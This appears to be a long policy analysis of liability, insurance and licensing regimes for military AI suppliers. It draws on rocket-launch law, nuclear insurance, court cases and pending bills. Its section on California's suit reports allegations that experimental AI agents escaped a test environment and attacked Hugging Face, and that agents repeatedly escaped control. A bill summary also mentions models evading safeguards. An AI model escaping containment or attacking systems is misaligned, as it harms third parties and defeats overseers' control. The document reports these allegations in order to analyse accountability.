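A required error rate protects people only if an official thinks to put it in the contract. A supplier that had to pay for its model's mistakes would have its own reason to look for them, and it can usually find and fix them more cheaply than anyone else.

Suppose the engineers behind the army's targeting software know that it performs badly on houses that people have moved back into, and that recent photographs for retraining it would cost $2 million. Retraining would prevent mistaken strikes that would lead to $9 million of claims. A company that expects to pay those claims will buy the photographs, but one that the courts protect will save $2 million by leaving the model alone, unless it retrains out of conscience or fear of losing the next contract. The duty to warn in *Boyle* would require the company to tell the army about the fault,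 but not to fix it.

Immunity also takes away the victims' remedy. The families of Iran Air's passengers received money because Iran took the United States to an international court. People whose government is weaker, or is fighting the United States, may have nobody to bring their case.

But the army, not the supplier, chooses the records, sets the time limit and decides whether to attack, so making the supplier pay for every mistake could give the army less reason to be careful.

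### When two parties control the risk

The economists Brennan, Kousky and Macauley (2009) studied a similar problem in rocket launches in *More Than a Wing and a Prayer*. The company built the rocket, but the Air Force decided whether to destroy it if it went off course. Each could make an accident more or less likely, and the law divided the cost of an accident between them. The economists asked how that division would affect the care each took.

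Their model makes these assumptions:

- The company and the government each decide how much to spend on care without seeing what the other has chosen.
- More care by either reduces the expected harm, but the more care one takes, the less the other's care adds.
- Both look only at average costs and are not especially afraid of a rare disaster.
- The company pays for damage up to the maximum probable loss, M, and the government pays the rest. The model ignores the top layer of very large claims because it is so unlikely to matter.

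If x is the damage to third parties, and the company and the government spend c₁ and c₂ on care, the best outcome for society is the one with the lowest total of

average x + c₁ + c₂

Each side should therefore keep spending until its last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. Under the indemnity, however, the company minimises its own spending, c₁, plus expected damage up to M dollars, and the government minimises its own spending, c₂, plus expected damage above M. Each ignores how much its care saves the other.

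The published formula for the company mistakenly leaves out the first M dollars of a large accident, which the formula for the government counts as paid by the company. Including them weakens the effect on the company but does not remove it, as long as the company's care reduces the government's losses.

In an invented example, a company must insure each launch for $90 million, and a launch can cause a $60 million accident or an $800 million one. The company and the government can each spend $1 million per launch on extra care. The company's care mostly prevents large accidents, and the government's mostly prevents small ones. Accidents are far more common here than in real life, to keep the numbers readable.

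| Who takes extra care | $60 million accidents in 10,000 launches | $800 million accidents in 10,000 launches | Expected harm per launch | Harm plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 40 | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| Company only | 300 | 20 | $3.4 million | $4.4 million |
| Government only | 200 | 30 | $3.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Both | 150 | 15 | $2.1 million | $4.1 million |

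Society does best if the company and the government both take extra care. But if neither does, the company's share of the expected harm is $2.76 million per launch. Extra care would cost the company $1 million and reduce its share to $1.98 million, saving it only $780,000. The government's own extra care would reduce its share from $2.84 million to $2.13 million, and that saving of $710,000 is also too small to justify the expense. If one side did take extra care, the other would gain even less by doing the same. Neither therefore does, and the total cost is $5.6 million instead of $4.1 million.

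Shared liability does not always make both sides careless. If the company's care affected only accidents below M, the indemnity would not directly change its incentives. The company might even take more care to make up for the government taking less. Brennan and colleagues conclude that total care falls short and that at least one side, possibly both, takes less care.

Their preferred rule is for the government to pay everything if the company took proper care, and for the company to pay everything if it did not. In the example, a careful company pays only its $1 million for care, while a careless one faces at least $3.6 million in expected claims, so it chooses care. The government then bears all the remaining harm and takes care too. The same figures give the results of other rules:

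| Who pays the victims | Who takes extra care | Total cost per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The company up to $90 million, the government above that | Neither | $5.6 million |
| The government, always | Government | $4.6 million |
| The company, always | Company | $4.4 million |
| The government if the company took care, otherwise the company | Both | $4.1 million |
| Nobody | Neither | $5.6 million, all of it borne by the victims |

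The last row most closely matches a mistaken wartime strike in which *Boyle* protects the supplier and the government is also immune. By this reckoning, making the supplier pay for everything would be a large improvement, but the army would still be too careless.

Under the preferred rule, somebody has to judge accurately whether the company took care. This is difficult for a rocket and harder for an AI model, because a court would have to decide how much testing on old records was enough without a settled standard.

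The order in which the parties act also matters, and the army acts last, since it sees what the software recommends before it attacks. Brennan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the party that acts last should be liable for the harm and should charge the other for any extra care it has to take. An army could bill its supplier for the analysts it needs to double-check an unreliable model. The supplier would then have a reason to improve the model, and the army would still have a reason to check it.

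### What the model leaves out

The economists acknowledged their model's limits. A launch company that loses a rocket over a town also loses the rocket, probably its customer's satellite and perhaps its next few contracts. It may take so much care to avoid those losses that the liability rule makes no difference to outsiders' safety. Licensing may also leave it little choice about safety.

The government does not act as a single careful buyer of safety either. Taxpayers fund any compensation, so Air Force officers may not count it as a cost. But officers may also be too cautious because they fear public anger after an accident. In that case an indemnity could help, because neighbours who expect compensation may be less likely to demand excessive safety rules or block launches.

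The indemnity also gives rocket companies very little incentive to skimp on safety. Using the original $1.5 billion ceiling, Brennan and colleagues valued the indemnity at $150 per launch, which is too little to make any sensible company cut back on an engine test.

Most of these reassurances are weaker for targeting software. A supplier loses no equipment when its program flags the wrong house. Its reputation may not suffer if the strike records are secret, and it needs no licence. Mistakes are also far more likely than a launch accident whose damage exceeds the insurance. The model therefore probably describes military AI better than it describes the launches it was built for.

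### Al Shimari v. CACI

The best-known American attempt to make a military contractor pay foreign victims lasted 18 years. Between October and December 2003, interrogators hired by CACI, a Virginia company, abused detainees at Abu Ghraib alongside American soldiers. The abuse included sexual assault, attacks with dogs and prolonged stress positions, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026).

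Detainees sued in 2008 with 20 claims. Sixteen years later only two of the claims were left, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. Both relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in American federal courts. The three remaining plaintiffs were a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist. The first jury, in April 2024, could not agree. That November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all.

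In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the award by two votes to one. Judge Henry Floyd rejected several defences that any military contractor might try:

- **Shared immunity.** CACI claimed the government's own immunity from suit. Floyd refused because CACI had not argued that the government authorised the specific acts.
- **Military judgement.** CACI said that courts should not review military decisions. Floyd replied that judges may not be able to decide whether military conduct was reasonable, but they can decide whether it was lawful.
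- **Combat.** The rule in *Saleh* blocked claims under state law, and Floyd held that it did not block these federal ones.
- **Secrecy.** CACI said that state secrets had hampered its defence. The trial had already taken place without revealing any, and CACI had still been able to contest the main facts.

Judge Marvin Quattlebaum dissented. He thought that the abuse had happened too far outside the United States for the statute to apply, and that the court should not have recognised a claim for conspiracy.

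Lawyers read the decision as a warning to the industry. Chambers' *Enemy of All Mankind* (2026) described the decision as fundamentally reshaping the law for contractors in operational environments, but the new law lasted less than six months.

In June the Supreme Court held in a different case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. It left open only the claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century, such as piracy. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct was comparable to piracy because the company had committed acts of cruelty for profit, beyond any foreign government's control. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit withdrew its March opinion in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026) and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. CACI had also asked the United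 States to reimburse it for any judgment, but the dismissal made that claim moot.

The judges dismissed the case because the law no longer gave the men a claim, not because they found that the jury had got the facts wrong. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so it does not itself prevent a new suit, but one about events in 2003 would probably be far too late. Salah Al-Ejaili, the journalist, still valued the verdict. "They believed us and sided with us," he said of the jury, quoted in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026).

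### From interrogators to software

Even at its strongest, *Al Shimari* would not have helped a family bombed because of a software error. CACI (2026) described the case as an attempt to hold it liable for soldiers' wrongs because it employed people who had allegedly conspired with those soldiers. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and engineers who train a model badly have not agreed with anyone to bomb civilians.

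*Cisco* is much closer to a software supplier's position. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement, said the American technology company Cisco had built surveillance tools that helped the Chinese government find and arrest them. They accused the company of aiding torture, forced labour and killings. One of them also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, held that "subjects" does not cover people who merely help the torturer from one or more steps away. A company that sells targeting software is usually at least one step away from the attack.

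A contractor's staff can be closer than that. *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) describes contractors who maintain drones, load their ammunition, help with take-off and landing, and study the live video. A single day's patrol by a Predator or Reaper could need up to 350 people, many of them contractors. The Air Force has said that contractors do not make targeting decisions, but according to a 2013 newspaper report, a contractor watching drone footage in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target. A supplier's analyst who knowingly helped soldiers attack civilians would be in a similar position to CACI's interrogators. Most mistakes by software suppliers, though, would be ordinary negligence.

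That leaves state tort law, where *Hencely* has made it easier to sue contractors that depart from the military's instructions. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that the Falun Gong plaintiffs are also trying to preserve their state-law claims. Foreign plaintiffs face further barriers, but a negligence claim over a defective product fits a software error better than a claim for conspiracy to torture does.

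### Strict liability and "war torts"

Negligence claims require proof that somebody was careless. Abou-Elias and Mauldin, in *(AI)mageddon*, point out that an autonomous weapon's error could come from its sensor, code, algorithm or orders, or from behaviour that nobody planned. They want rules that settle in advance who is responsible for what.

Strict liability is one such rule. It would require the supplier to pay for the harm its weapon caused, however careful it had been, much as a launching state pays for damage on the ground. A victim's family would not have to show which line of code was wrong. The rule would also make suppliers take into account the harm that reasonable precautions do not prevent. Brennan and colleagues note that under a negligence rule, a careful launch company will launch too often, because each flight still puts strangers at some risk and the company does not pay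 for the resulting harm. By the same reasoning, a careful supplier might sell an autonomous weapon for use in cities even when the deaths it would still cause outweigh its value.

The rule would need to specify when a supplier is liable. A supplier should not have to pay when soldiers deliberately use an accurate weapon against the target they chose. Liability might apply only when an autonomous weapon attacks something its operator did not intend, or when targeting software misidentifies a building. The second case is harder to judge because the officer could have checked the software's identification.

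The law professor Rebecca Crootof would make the state pay instead. In a 2016 article, *War Torts*, Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could destroy a village or shoot down an airliner without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of a war crime. Crootof proposed holding states responsible for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons they use. A later article with the same main title extended the idea to lawful attacks that injure civilians, whatever the weapon.

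Making the government liable suits victims, who could claim from a defendant that can afford to pay. It does little to make suppliers careful unless the government passes the cost on, for instance through contracts that require suppliers to reimburse it for errors in the software. States would also have to accept a new obligation, and those that fight most often have the most to lose from it.

Opponents of making suppliers pay have three main objections. The first is that the bills could be ruinous. The software that correctly identifies 95% of the 2,000 buildings it flags would get 100 wrong. If the army attacked half of those and killed three people in each, compensation at the FAA's $3 million per casualty would come to $450 million, more than twice the maximum value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon. A small supplier would go bankrupt long before it had paid that much, so liability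 beyond what it could pay would not make it any more careful.

A cap on liability would help, as would a government promise to cover the excess, although such promises tend to last longer than planned. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what the nuclear industry could owe after an accident, and expected private insurance to take over within ten years. It had renewed the act five times by 2009. The $450 million is also a real cost, which the families bear if the supplier doesn't.

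Secrecy is a harder problem, because a supplier might be unable to defend itself without revealing how the weapon chooses targets, and a family might need the same information to prove its case. *Al Shimari* reached a verdict without exposing secrets, but it concerned events two decades earlier in a prison already widely known from photographs. Software in current use would be far more sensitive. Strict liability reduces this problem because the court would not have to examine the design. The court would still have to establish that the software caused the attack, and the army holds the records needed to show this.

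Finally, companies might stop taking military work. This worry is most serious for the makers of general AI models, because they have large civilian businesses to protect. A court award for a military error could put everything the company owns at risk, while the contract might bring in a small part of its income. Such a company could reasonably decide the work was not worth it. Specialist weapons makers have nowhere else to sell, so they would be more likely to stay and charge more.

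### California's suit against OpenAI

A civilian case shows what a claim over autonomous software can look like when military legal defences do not apply. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, apparently the first American state to do so over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

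The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment with known types of weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

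California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition. It wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works and impose civil penalties, but the relief named in the complaint's title does not include damages for Hugging Face or anyone else. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

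The state's theory fits military AI in one respect. It blames the company for decisions it made about safeguards, testing and monitoring months before any harm, so the agents' unpredictability is a reason for more care, not an excuse. The state argues in its complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A family could make the same argument about a supplier that knew its model handled old records badly and sold it anyway.

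A military supplier could raise defences that OpenAI probably cannot. It could rely on *Boyle*, or show that the military had ordered the conduct that caused the harm. It could also try CACI's defences of shared immunity, military judgement and secrecy, though the court rejected them in the March ruling that it later withdrew.

These defences depend on the government's part in the harm, so they would be much weaker if a supplier's AI agents escaped from its own laboratory. Suppose a military hacking tool attacked a hospital while a company was testing it. To use these defences, the company would have to show that the military had approved the faulty test environment or authorised the attack, and an order for a finished tool would prove neither. Courts could therefore hold suppliers liable for careless development at home even if they kept protecting them from claims about the battlefield.

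Getting the facts would still be difficult. California has subpoena powers, yet it complains that OpenAI has given it mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A family suing from abroad would have less power to demand documents, and the Pentagon might support the company if it refused to hand them over.

### Does liability change designs?

There is very little evidence that making contractors pay for harm changes defence firms' designs. Brennan and colleagues worked out what rational companies and governments would do, but did not test whether real ones behave that way. They could not have learned much from launch data, since American companies carried out only 84 commercial launches between 1999 and 2009 and none harmed an outsider.

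Research on small private aircraft comes closer, because manufacturers and users share control of the risk. A 1994 American law freed manufacturers from most liability for these planes once they were 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to have accidents after they passed that age, and that owners and pilots seemed to take more care. This supports the economists' point that shifting liability affects both sides. It is weak evidence about design, because the manufacturer had finished each plane at least 18 years earlier. For military AI, it suggests that the army might check targets less carefully if it expected the supplier to pay for mistakes.

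CACI is also a poor test. Its managers would have had to foresee in 2003 a verdict that came 21 years later and stood for less than two years, and the case concerned how they supervised people rather than how they designed a product. *Hencely* could be a better test, since it exposed contractors to more claims in April 2026 without changing much else. Researchers could compare suppliers' testing before and after the ruling, but they would need records that suppliers and the Pentagon rarely publish.

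## The case for licensing and compulsory insurance of military AI suppliers

A court can examine a supplier's testing only after people have died, and only if it can get the records. A licensing body could demand those records before the army installed the software. Launch law offers a model because it requires a company to pass an outside check and buy insurance before the government will share its largest losses.

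Under this bargain, the supplier of the army's targeting software might apply to a body outside the Pentagon, which would check the software against a maximum error rate. If the software passed, the supplier would buy $100 million of insurance, and the government would promise to pay claims above that, up to $2 billion. If mistaken strikes then led to $450 million of claims that courts accepted, the insurer would pay $100 million and the government would pay $350 million, so the victims' families would get their money and the supplier would stay in business.

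Proposals of this kind for military AI are rare, and none appears to include every element of the launch regime. The academic proposals are for civilian developers. The bills in Congress on military AI would require suppliers to report to the Pentagon, but reporting is only one of a launch licensee's duties. The nearest existing law is the SAFETY Act, which combines approval, insurance and capped liability but rarely applies on the battlefield. A military scheme would therefore have to adapt civilian provisions, some of which are poorly suited to military use.

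### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, is the usual model. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, an online survey by the writer SWK, describes the Act's layers of coverage as they stood in about 2022. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has since raised the amounts for inflation.

| Layer | Who pays | About 2022 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
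| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $450 million | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of every reactor in the country | Up to $131 million per reactor, $12.45 billion in all | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more | Up to 5% more |
| Beyond that | Congress decides | No set amount | No set amount |

Price-Anderson differs from launch law mainly in its second layer. Once the insurance runs out, the company's competitors pay next instead of the taxpayer. If the eight firms that signed Pentagon agreements in May 2026 each promised up to $50 million after an accident at any of them, together they could cover the $350 million above the insurance, at about $44 million each. Each firm would then have a reason to ask how the others test their software.

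Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar scheme for developers of the most capable civilian AI models. It would apply to events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to insure that liability. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim from no one else.

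A cap on liability need not encourage carelessness, because a company can never pay more than it has anyway. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself, so that the insurance made more money available than unlimited liability would. Trout thinks raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would probably make developers do less work rather than safer work.

Insurance also deals with what economists call the winner's curse, in which the company that most underestimates the danger often gets ahead because it spends the least on avoiding it. A premium makes that company pay for the risk at the start. The same problem could arise in military contracts, since a supplier that skips the tests on old records can offer the army a lower price.

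Nuclear insurers help oversee plant safety as well as collecting premiums, which averaged about $1.3 million per site in 2022. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 22 companies, sends specialist engineers to inspect the plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. Some owners also insure through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When the institute's warnings about one plant were ignored, it took them to the owner's board and to the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. No comparable insurance pool or industry institute inspects the suppliers of targeting software.

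Exclusive liability is the part of the nuclear regime least suited to military AI. A nuclear company runs its own reactor, but the supplier of targeting software does not choose the records or order the attack. If victims could claim only from the supplier, the army would have less reason to check what the software recommended, as the model by Brennan and colleagues would predict. Trout's argument assumes that the developer can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. This is more plausible when a system acts more independently, so the argument is more convincing for an autonomous weapon than for a program that advises an officer.

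The nuclear model also has a gap, because the Price-Anderson Act excludes claims that arise from an act of war, as ordinary liability policies usually do. The exclusion matters little for power stations, but most of the harm from military AI would fall within it.

### A government insurer that charges for risk

The government can cover risks that private insurers will not. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity for civilian developers whose training runs exceed a computing-power threshold, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Unlike launch companies, these developers would pay for their indemnity, through a fee for each training run based on its risk.

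Earlier schemes priced risk crudely or not at all. Launch operators pay nothing for their indemnity. Nuclear operators paid the government a fee based on the plant's maximum power, so running the plant more carefully did not lower the fee.

Under Trout's plan, a government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each one was. If the experts put the chance of a $50 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, for example, the expected loss would be $5 million, and the fee could start from that figure.

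Developers would have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. The main part of the score is

log (share of experts who gave the answer ÷ share the experts predicted would give it)

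Suppose 30% of the experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, although the group had predicted that only 15% would. Those experts each score log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% each score log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19, because the group had predicted 85%. Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. This works only if each expert believes that most of the others are honest, so Trout would make sure that the great majority were independent. Whoever runs the survey could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

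Trout's proposal is attractive for weapons because a company could reveal how dangerous it thought its system was without revealing how the system worked. But few independent experts have the clearances to assess a secret targeting tool, and a survey dominated by suppliers and officers would lose the protection the proposal relies on. A fee per training run would also be a poor measure of risk, since an army could use the same model to order spare parts or to find targets. A military version should base the fee on how the model is used. Even then, the experts might not be able to produce good figures.

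Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. Four contributions of $1 million would give a project $16 million, including $12 million from the government, while a single contribution of $4 million would attract no public money. Suppliers that all needed a better way to detect stale records would therefore gain by funding it jointly, although the government would have to stop one company from posing as several.

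The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different proposal for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases when the harm was a sign of a much larger danger. Trout objects that juries would have to guess at the connection, and that a developer might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Both objections are stronger for weapons, because the smaller cases would often be secret.

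Trout also wants the programme to have an expiry date, as the launch indemnity does, or to transfer risk back to the companies over time.

### When insurers make companies safer

Any insurance can make its buyer less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses more than make up for that. Some insurers enforce safety codes, audit their clients and pay for research. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, settled for box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information.

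Trout's test has two steps. The first is to ask whether companies were taking too little care before they had insurance. This is less likely when a product hurts its own buyers, who can go elsewhere, than when the risk is a rare catastrophe that would hurt other people, particularly if the companies are overconfident and racing for market share. The second is to ask whether the insurer can get companies to take more care, which depends on the risk, the policyholders, the kind of insurer and the structure of the market.

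Trout concludes that a narrow insurance requirement would be better than a broad rule that AI companies hold some insurance. Under the narrow requirement, a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because it would then be checking its own work.

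The first step of the argument clearly applies to military AI, because the people in a wrongly identified house are not customers who could switch to a more careful supplier. The second step is the problem, because an insurer that cannot see the strike records cannot tell a careful supplier from a careless one. Insurers could do more about accidents during development, such as the escape of a hacking tool, because they could inspect the supplier's laboratory without needing access to a war zone.

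*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the civilian market. Most insurance of AI agents there is accidental. It comes from older policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have not priced it. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. A shared pool like the nuclear one would have the same weakness if several military suppliers had built on the same model. The report estimates that private cover could reach billions of dollars at most by 2030. For the worst cases, including loss of control over an AI system, it suggests a mutual insurer for developers, catastrophe bonds and government backing.

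These authors have an interest in the answer. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and several people who co-wrote the 2026 report work for insurers and brokers, which would gain from a compulsory market. But the report acknowledges how unready insurers are and does not claim they could carry the extreme risks alone.

### What Congress has proposed

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, would have been large enough, but a start-up with a $20 million contract for targeting software would not have to report anything.

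The covered companies would tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who had access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any time a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of realising that the problem was material.

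A launch licensee has wider duties than the bill, as Vincent describes it, would give an AI supplier:

| | Launch licensee | Large AI supplier under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence before the first flight | A contract, but no licence |
| Danger to outsiders | Numerical limits for every launch | No limit |
| Insurance | Up to the maximum probable loss | None |
| Routine checks | Compares flight data with its assumptions after each flight | Certifies its information every 90 days |
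| After something goes wrong | Investigates, and resolves safety problems before flying again | Reports within 72 hours or seven days |
| Who receives the information | A civilian regulator | The customer |

The 90-day certificate is a good idea because it would make somebody at the company look for problems even when nothing had gone wrong. But the bill mainly protects the Pentagon from spies, thieves and models that are hard to control. If a model too often misidentified homes as command posts, that might not count as "concerning" behaviour, though the regulations could define it that way.

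Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Its contents could still pass as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, where Banks describes working on a similar reporting duty (Fox, *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*). The House may want something weaker. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered an amendment that would give AI contractors non-binding security guidance (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

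Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closer to a licence. It would bar the Pentagon from deploying "high-consequence" AI until an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior had confirmed in writing that it met certain requirements. These include realistic testing, legal review, a record of known failure modes, and logs that investigators could use after a mistake. The category expressly includes software that recommends targets for lethal operations, so the army's program would get the senior review that Directive 3000.09 does not require.

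The approval would still come from inside the Pentagon, so the buyer would go on checking its own purchases. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June (*S. 4656*, 2026).

Other proposals would supply parts of a licensing system. A House subcommittee wants a Pentagon programme to track AI incidents and protect people who report them, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for 2026 already requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, and an outside licensing body could use the same method. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill for a board to review cyber and AI incidents. Such a board could improve on launch practice, in which the operator usually investigates its own accident.

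### Inspectors inside the companies

Some AI companies have given outsiders access without being legally required to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

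OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is more access than the public gets to an FAA accident file, and it shows that a company can open its laboratory to inspectors and still release models. But these evaluators come by invitation, without the legal powers of a bank examiner, and they cannot refuse a licence. Like Anthropic's own staff, they also cannot see what military users ask Claude or check how it performs on real targets.

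### Why civilian law seldom helps

Laws on civilian AI tend not to cover military work. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Software used only to pick out buildings to bomb is therefore exempt from the duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight that the Act sets for programs that sort job applications.

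According to its preamble, the EU AI Act excludes military AI because national security is the responsibility of member states and because international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The first reason reflects the limits of the EU's powers, but the second is less reassuring because international law leaves states to review their own weapons.

The exclusion has limits. If an army lent its targeting software to the police, the Act would apply to that use. A company that sells a general model to civilians must follow the Act's rules for that model, even if an army buys it too. The Act may therefore make battlefield use somewhat safer through better testing of the underlying model, but nobody has to test the version that the army uses to find command posts.

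The United States has fewer AI rules from which military systems could be exempted. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill for independent audits of large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Another proposal, the FRONTIER bill, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including loss of control of a model even if nobody is harmed. Both bills concern developers rather than the armies that use their models.

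### Could an outside body do the job?

A civilian licensing body would need secret information about how an enemy might deceive the software, but civilians with clearances already inspect some of the country's most secret weapons work. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to examine safety at the plants that build and maintain nuclear weapons. The board is independent of the Energy Department, which runs the plants, although the Secretary of Energy can reject its recommendations. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for private insurers, which normally spread large risks among many other companies, some of them foreign. That is another reason to expect the government to become the main insurer.

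Delay is a more serious objection. If a supplier released a model every three months and the licensing body took 180 days to review each one, as the FAA may for a launch, two newer models would be out by the time the body approved the first. In wartime, the first might be useless by then.

Like a launch licence for a family of rockets, a licence for military AI could let the supplier update its model as long as each version passed an agreed set of tests. Emergencies would need an exception. Gillibrand's June bill normally requires the Pentagon to notify Congress 15 days before a new kind of deployment, but allows notice up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Emergency permission to use unlicensed software should end after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, or suppliers would have little reason to apply for the ordinary licence.

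The armed forces can also argue that civilians would count a weapon's mistakes and overlook the soldiers it saves, as with the automatic gun. That objection applies to the decision to use a weapon, but not to much of the testing. The FAA licenses launches without judging whether a satellite is worth launching. A licensing body could likewise check whether the supplier had measured the error rate honestly, on records like the ones the army would use, and whether the rate was below a published limit. Commanders would still decide whether to rely on the software in a particular battle. Congress should set the limit, because it amounts to a decision about how many bystanders the country will put at risk.

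A licensing body could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. The FAA has trouble keeping engineers whom rocket companies want to hire. An AI regulator would have more trouble, because few people understand the most capable models and most of them work for, or hope to work for, a handful of firms. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER bill would have Congress's auditor report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent. A military licensing body would need the same check on its independence from the Pentagon, which would control much of its information and want quick approvals. Insurers would help counter capture because they stood to lose money, but only for losses the government did not cover.

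The supplier's side of the bargain may be the hardest to arrange. Launch companies accepted compulsory insurance in exchange for relief from liability, but a defence supplier that can rely on *Boyle* already has that kind of relief without a licence. Its insurer would also have few claims to pay, and so little reason to inspect anything. Because of *Hencely*, Congress has somewhat more to offer suppliers, but it would lose that leverage if it restored the wider immunity unconditionally.

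## Can the harm from a military AI system be estimated in advance?

A licensing body can enforce an error limit only if somebody can measure the errors. An insurer also needs to know what each error would cost. Other ways of controlling suppliers depend less on forecasts. A court assesses harm after it has happened, and a contract can ban the use of records more than 90 days old without anyone knowing how many lives the ban will save. If nobody can forecast the harm from military AI, the case for copying launch law is much weaker, and the armed forces have a better claim to judge each use themselves.

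### What makes a launch predictable

The FAA's calculations depend on five advantages:

- The operator plans the rocket's path before the flight, so the FAA knows which places it could reach.
- Physics determines where the pieces fall, and engineers can model this from the rocket's speed and height and the wind.
- Population maps show how many people are under the path, and the operator can clear the most dangerous areas.
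- Each launch is a separate event. After a failure, the operator must fix any safety problem before it flies again.
- Rockets have failed often enough over the decades to give engineers a starting figure even for a new design.

Even with these advantages, GAO found it difficult to estimate the losses from a rare catastrophe. Military AI has some of these advantages on a test range but loses most of them in war.

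### Illustration 1: a drone on a test range

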